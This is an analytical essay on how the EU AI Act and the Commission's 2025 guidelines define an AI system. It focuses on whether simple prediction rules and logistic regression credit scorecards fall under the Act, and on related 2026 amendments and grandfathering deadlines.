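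In a footnote to this passage, the Commission mentions Article 111(2), a "grandfathering" clause for systems already in use before 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report explains that these systems come under the high-risk rules only after a substantial modification, although the clause does not cover prohibited practices and is less generous to public authorities. The footnote does little to support the age criterion, because the clause presupposes that old systems can be AI and protects particular systems, not every new program that uses an old method.

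### Simple prediction systems

In paragraph 49, the Commission excludes all systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically rely on machine learning. Most of its examples use averages as predictions. One program predicts that a share will trade at its historical average price, so that analysts can see whether a more advanced model would add anything. Others estimate how long customer support will take to resolve a request, or how many items a shop will sell each day.

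Another example is a program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow. If the seven daily temperatures were 11, 13, 12, 14, 16, 15 and 17 °C, the program forecasts their average, 14 °C. It does not account for the warming over the week. A straight line fitted to the same temperatures rises by about 0.93 °C a day and gives a forecast of about 17.7 °C.

The average can count as machine learning because it is the best answer to a very simple learning problem. Suppose a training program must choose a single number to forecast every day's temperature, and must minimise the sum of the squared errors. The best choice is always the average. For the week above, the average of 14 gives a sum of 28, while 13 and 15 both give 35. Yet the Commission also lists a survey average under basic data processing, where it says no learning takes place. The only difference is that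 the temperature program uses its average as a prediction.

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale that grades systems by how far data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs. The right-hand column illustrates the scale with systems that forecast temperature.

| Level | What the data determine | A temperature forecaster at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the rule | Always gives last week's average |
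| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people fixed | Fits a straight line to past temperatures |
| 2 | Which of several prepared alternatives to use | Selects the most useful of ten weather measurements for its formula |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Builds a decision tree from past weather records |
| 4 | The features that the rule uses, as well as the rule | Trains a neural network on raw satellite images |

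Poretschkin and Naeven regard systems at level 0 as certainly outside the definition and those at levels 3 and 4 as capable of inference. They consider levels 1 and 2 unclear. The scale does not show where the threshold lies or cover logic-based systems, but it at least compares systems by how they came to produce their outputs.

Paragraph 49 uses a different test, based on results. Taken literally, it would exclude the neural network at level 4 whenever its forecasts were no better than the average. The same network might count as AI where the weather is changeable but not on a tropical coast where it barely varies from day to day. A provider could even escape the Act by building a model that forecasts poorly. Spinhoven (2025) warns in *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, a blog post for a Dutch IT company, that providers will claim their models are too simple to count as AI.

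ICCL dismisses performance as an "excuse" for leaving AI techniques out, while the law firm Reed Smith reads the paragraph literally, as a threshold that a system's performance must meet. The Act offers little support for such a threshold. Article 3(18), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "performance" as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and Article 3(1) does not require a system to work well to count as an AI system.

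The Commission probably meant a narrower exclusion. Its examples are trivial rules used as baselines for judging better models, and excluding those rules is reasonable. But it wrote "all machine-based systems" and did not specify which learning rules are basic or how close to a baseline a system's performance must be.

### Do the examples have a common logic?

Data Protection Report complains that the examples "lack an obvious underlying logic", and Technology's Legal Edge describes the exclusions as "apparently arbitrary exceptions". Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* similarly finds it unclear when a system crosses from basic computation to AI.

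Technology's Legal Edge overstates its case by listing expert systems and Bayesian models among the excluded software. Paragraph 39 names expert systems as AI, and the guidelines do not mention Bayesian models. But the broader complaint is fair. The Commission excludes the database query because of how it works, the weather model because of what it is for, and the temperature forecast because of how well it performs. A developer with a new program does not know which of these considerations takes priority when they conflict.

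The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, which speaks for a professional society of computer scientists, argued before the guidelines appeared that classification should depend on risk, not on the technical nature of the model. CEPS recommended considering systems' potential effects on society as well as their technical characteristics. The Commission could not have gone far in this direction, since risk is not part of Article 3(1).

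### The Commission's defence of a flexible boundary

The Commission did not reply to these objections individually, but the guidelines contain several general arguments that are relevant to them. The Commission explains in paragraph 6 that it offers no mechanical test or exhaustive list because AI systems vary widely and because, under recital 12, the definition should be flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological change.

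This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a complete list. The annex of techniques in the 2021 proposal had shown the drawbacks of such a list. Even Linklaters accepts that a bright line is impossible and that many areas of law have a grey zone. According to Reed Smith, case-by-case assessment keeps the definition adaptable but gives companies less certainty.

The list's incompleteness is a weaker answer to the complaint about inconsistent reasons, because an incomplete list can still guide people if its examples follow a principle they can extend to new cases. In the consultation, the Commission had written that the guidelines were "expected to provide methodology" for distinguishing AI from simpler software, but it did not supply one. Paragraph 61 comes closest, with its instruction to look at the "specific architecture and functionality" of each system, but neither covers how long people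 have used a method.

The European Commission can revise the guidelines, which it called "designed to evolve over time" when it announced them. A revision could fix most of the problems in paragraphs 41 to 51, and removing the contradiction with recital 12 would take only a few words. But the Commission left these paragraphs unchanged when it adopted the guidelines in July 2025, and a later revision would do little for a company that has to classify its software now.

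Finally, the Commission notes in paragraph 63 that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Linklaters largely agrees that this makes the boundary less important. It calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and expects that the technology behind the most heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to count as AI under any reading of the definition. This answer is convincing for the chess program and the weather model, since their classification has little practical effect. Data Protection Report accordingly advises companies to check whether a use could be prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties before considering the definition.

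The argument depends on Linklaters' assumption that high-risk uses involve sophisticated technology. But lenders have used simple statistical models to score loan applicants for decades. When such a model makes a high-risk decision, the heaviest duties apply only if it is classified as an AI system.

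## Logistic regression and credit scoring

Under point 5(b) of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Many lenders calculate credit scores with a logistic regression model, so they face the high-risk duties only if such a model counts as an AI system.

If a credit-scoring program counts as an AI system, its provider has few ways to avoid the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that this exemption never covers systems that profile people. A program that uses someone's personal data to estimate whether they will repay a loan almost certainly profiles them.

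### How the method works

A lender uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that a borrower will default:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and each *w* is the weight of that fact. A positive weight raises the estimated risk and a negative one lowers it. The constant *b* is the value of *z* when every *x* is zero. The sum *z* can be any number, and the first part of the formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

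Suppose *b* is −3, each recent late payment adds 0.8, and each thousand euros of monthly income subtracts 0.2. For an applicant who earns €3,000 and has paid late twice, *z* is −3 + 1.6 − 0.6 = −2, which gives a probability of default of about 12%. Without the late payments, *z* would be −3.6 and the probability about 2.7%.

People choose which facts to include and decide that the formula will add them up. A training program then searches for the weights and the constant that make the outcomes in the lender's past records most probable. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore put logistic regression at level 1 of their scale, one of the two levels whose status they consider unclear.

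### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes systems for improving optimisation and gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of established optimisation methods. The finance industry takes this to exclude regression itself. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper on behalf of about 2,500 banks, insurers and other financial companies, treats regression as a mathematical optimisation method that the Commission has explicitly excluded. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026) reads the guidelines the same way and extends the point to generalised linear models (GLMs), the family that includes linear and logistic regression.

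ICCL argues that the Commission excluded regression only when it is used to speed up optimisation. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its decision-making model. ICCL reasons that an authority using logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance is adjusting a decision-making model, so the system is AI. The same argument would cover a lender's scorecard.

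ICCL's conclusion fits the grammar of paragraph 42 better, because the paragraph gives regression as an example of the methods that the excluded systems speed up, and a scorecard doesn't speed up regression. ICCL's argument from paragraph 45 is weaker. The Commission is discussing automatic self-adjustment there, and a typical scorecard stays fixed between updates, so the argument works only if fitting the weights during development counts as an adjustment.

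The industry can point to the Commission's remark about long use. That remark fits regression, which is an old method, better than it fits the systems the sentence actually excludes, such as fairly new machine-learning shortcuts for simulating clouds. It would also have been odd for the Commission to name the methods companies had asked about in the consultation if it did not intend to exempt them.

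The industry's reading, that regression as such is exempt, is hard to reconcile with other parts of the guidelines. Fitting a scorecard to data on past borrowers, labelled by whether they defaulted, is supervised learning, which the Commission classes as AI. A developer could also use logistic regression to build the trained spam filter the Commission describes, and under the industry's reading that filter would not be AI.

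The drafting history does not settle whether the Act's definition of an AI system covers logistic regression. The Council classed the method as machine learning in 2022, but legislators later dropped the Council's whole list of example techniques. The method's absence from the final Act is therefore weak evidence of what legislators thought about it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported on 5 February that the guidelines had been delayed because Commission departments disagreed about whether the law should cover logistic regression as lenders use it for credit scoring. The guidelines came out the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector, and above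 all the banks, had requested. The banks may well be right about what the Commission meant. A late compromise between departments might also explain why both sides can cite the same sentence in their favour, though this is only a guess.

### Two scorecards from the same records

Lenders usually build a scorecard in several steps, though both readings treat a credit score as the product of a single formula. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with ten facts about each person and a record of whether they later fell more than 90 days behind on a debt. For ethical reasons they removed age and number of dependants. They used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and the rest to test them.

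The first step is binning, which means dividing each fact into ranges, such as monthly incomes between 3,000 and 5,000. Each range, or bin, then receives a "weight of evidence":

WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

For borrowers who had recently been 30 to 59 days late at least twice, the value was about −1.9, because the proportion of defaulters who fell into this bin was more than six times the proportion of good borrowers who did. The developer uses these values as inputs to a logistic regression and finally converts the result into points.

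For the first scorecard, a decision-tree program chose the bin boundaries by searching for the splits that best separated defaulters from other borrowers. It had to put at least 5% of the records in each bin and keep the direction of each effect consistent so that, for example, a higher income could never count against an applicant. A second program then added facts one at a time, as long as each improved the predictions by at least a set amount. For the second scorecard, Poretschkin and Naeven looked at tables of default rates and moved the boundaries by hand. They kept every fact that separated good from bad borrowers well enough to pass a fixed threshold.

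| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of the bins | Decision tree (level 3a) | People (level 0) |
| Choice of facts | Stepwise program (level 2) | People, using a fixed threshold |
| Weights | Logistic regression (level 1) | Logistic regression (level 1) |
| Level of the whole system | 3a | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
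| Points for two or more late payments | −28 | −29 |

AUROC measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two scorecards have almost the same AUROC. The gap is somewhat wider for average precision, which Poretschkin and Naeven consider more robust when few borrowers default.

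Level 3a is the part of level 3 in which people can read the rule built from data. On Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis, the semi-automated scorecard is therefore an AI system and the manual one may not be, although both use logistic regression and perform about equally well. An authority that looked only at the final formula would wrongly put the semi-automated scorecard at level 1. It would also have to examine how the developer chose the bins and the facts.

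The result depends on a rule that Poretschkin and Naeven admit they introduced tacitly, that the step with the highest level determines the level of the whole system. This seems reasonable, since otherwise a developer could hide a neural network behind a simple final formula. The low rating of the manual scorecard is easier to dispute. A fixed threshold for deciding which facts to keep leaves little to human judgement, so one could place that step at level 2. The people who set the bin boundaries also studied default rates calculated from the same data and adjusted the bins to separate borrowers as well as possible.

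Human involvement can also change a system's level late in the process. Poretschkin and Naeven keep the scorecard at level 3a if an expert merges two similar bins that the tree produced, but they no longer count the tree towards the level if the expert discards its boundaries and sets new ones. A lender could therefore lower its scorecard's level by having staff redo by hand what a program had already done, perhaps with very similar results. The tree and the people arrived at identical bins for one of the facts, the number of payments 30 to 59 days late.

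Although the industry's slogan is that regression is not AI, the German Banking Industry Committee concedes that a regression model can be part of an AI system when other components materially shape its decisions. One of its criteria is that a method influences the selection or generation of the model's inputs in a way that fixed rules do not fully determine. The decision tree in the first scorecard arguably meets this criterion. The Committee could reply that the tree was used only once, before deployment, and that anyone can reproduce the result. But Poretschkin and Naeven describe tree-based binning as a common way to build scorecards, so even the Committee's test might cover many of the scorecards lenders use today.

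### Should a simple model escape the rules?

The main argument for exempting regression is that it is transparent. In an opinion on the proposed amendments to the Act, the European Central Bank (2026) describes generalised linear models as "inherently interpretable and transparent", because a small, stable set of parameters fully explains their results. In its view, the duties for high-risk systems mainly address "black boxes" whose workings people cannot follow.

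Transparency is only part of what the duties are for. In a recital to the 2026 amendment, legislators named bias, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among the risks. A regression model can be easy to read and still discriminate. Poretschkin and Naeven had to remove age from their data themselves. A lender that left it in could easily see how much weight the model gave to age, but would be no less likely to use it in lending decisions. Transparency makes such a problem easier to find only if someone checks for it.

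A second argument is that financial companies already answer to supervisors. The German Banking Industry Committee lists independent validation, regular testing against actual outcomes, change controls and audit trails, and warns of duplicate regulation. The European Central Bank gives the example of the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The Act does not treat these models as high-risk, but banking law requires them to play an essential role in approving credit, which ties them closely to the scoring models that the Act does regulate. Two authorities could examine the linked models at different times and give conflicting instructions.

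The Act is not redundant, despite this overlap. The European Central Bank acknowledges in the same opinion that banking supervisors have a different mandate and generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act. Their job is to keep banks sound, and a sound bank can still treat some applicants unfairly. The Act reduces duplication by treating banks as compliant with some of its duties if they meet similar ones in financial law. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that in November 2025 the European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules, though the law firm doubts that they fit together smoothly.

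The most persuasive argument for an exemption is that without one, the law would encourage the opaque models that worry lawmakers most. *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), published in June by the German Association of Actuaries, warns that companies have less reason to choose a transparent model if it brings largely the same duties as a complex one.

Civil society groups start from the effect on people. In ICCL's example, a decision about public assistance can leave someone without essential support, and the harm of a wrong refusal doesn't depend on how complicated the calculation was. On the two scorecards, for example, an applicant with two or more late payments of 30 to 59 days scores lower than one with none, by 36 points on the semi-automated scorecard and 37 on the manual one. Since 20 points double the estimated odds of avoiding default, either scorecard makes the late payer's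 odds about three and a half times worse, and the applicant couldn't tell which one the lender had used.

These arguments are mostly about which systems deserve strict rules. Article 3(1) does not mention transparency, existing supervision or the cost of compliance, so these arguments bear more directly on the list of high-risk uses than on the definition. The European Central Bank asked for an explicit exclusion of generalised linear models from the *high-risk* category when lenders use them for credit scoring, unless they are part of a more complex AI system. It suggested clarifying both the Act and paragraph 42 of the guidelines, so it probably did not think the Commission had already settled the matter.

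The German Association of Actuaries goes further and argues that classical regression is not AI. It compares the method with each element of Article 3(1) and finds that autonomy, adaptiveness and inference are missing. However, adaptiveness is optional, and the threshold for autonomy is so low that a model that calculates a price unattended should meet it. On inference, the Association argues that experts specify the whole equation in advance, including its parameters. Yet in its own example, a formula for predicting motor insurance claims, it notes that a real insurer would have to estimate the parameters from its own portfolio, and the other side's argument relies on that step.

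### The dispute in 2026

The Digital Omnibus gave the industry a chance to have the law itself changed. On 13 April, the head of EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, proposed an amendment that would remove generalised linear models and the more flexible generalised additive models from the high-risk category. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe, the proposal covered models that insurers use under human supervision for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which Annex III also lists. Legislators changed neither Annex III nor the definition of an AI system. EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) shows that the supervisor raised the matter with the Commission again on 10 July, two days after the date of the amending regulation. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL calls the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty"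 and wants the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression explicitly.

German companies feared losing the exemption they thought they had. In its paper of 23 April, the German Banking Industry Committee cited signs that the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering its interpretation and extending the definition to common statistical methods. It did not say what the signs were, so it is hard to judge how likely the change was. It also said that some national supervisors were struggling to interpret the definition, and asked the Commission to confirm the earlier position. It argued that companies had planned their investments around the February 2025 guidelines and that a reversal would upset those plans. The complaint about predictability is fair, but the guidelines were never binding. The German actuaries were more cautious in June and accepted that a grey area remained.

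On 19 May, the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. According to DLA Piper, they define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score as a quantified representation of it. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces credit scores can be high-risk. The guidelines cover mortgages and ordinary loans but not special loans, such as those for leisure. The exception for fraud detection is narrow. Systems that calculate a bank's capital requirements are usually not high-risk if the bank does not also use them to score individuals.

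All of this helps a lender only after it has established that its software is an AI system. DLA Piper observes that this step is often the difficult one in finance, even with the 2025 guidelines.

### More time, and a later cut-off for existing systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave lenders more time by moving the start of the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

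The cut-off date in Article 111(2), the grandfathering clause, has also moved and is now the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. If a private lender puts a scorecard into service before then, the high-risk duties will apply only if someone significantly changes its design on or after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

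This gives lenders a reason to finish new scorecards before December 2027 and then leave them alone. But scorecards become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, so lenders refit them from time to time. A lender that only recalculates the weights can argue that the design is the same. This is harder to argue for the kind of update the German actuaries describe, in which experts specify the model afresh, estimate it on newly selected data and validate it again. The actuaries present this process as proof that people, not the software, control the model, but it could also end the model's protection under Article 111(2).
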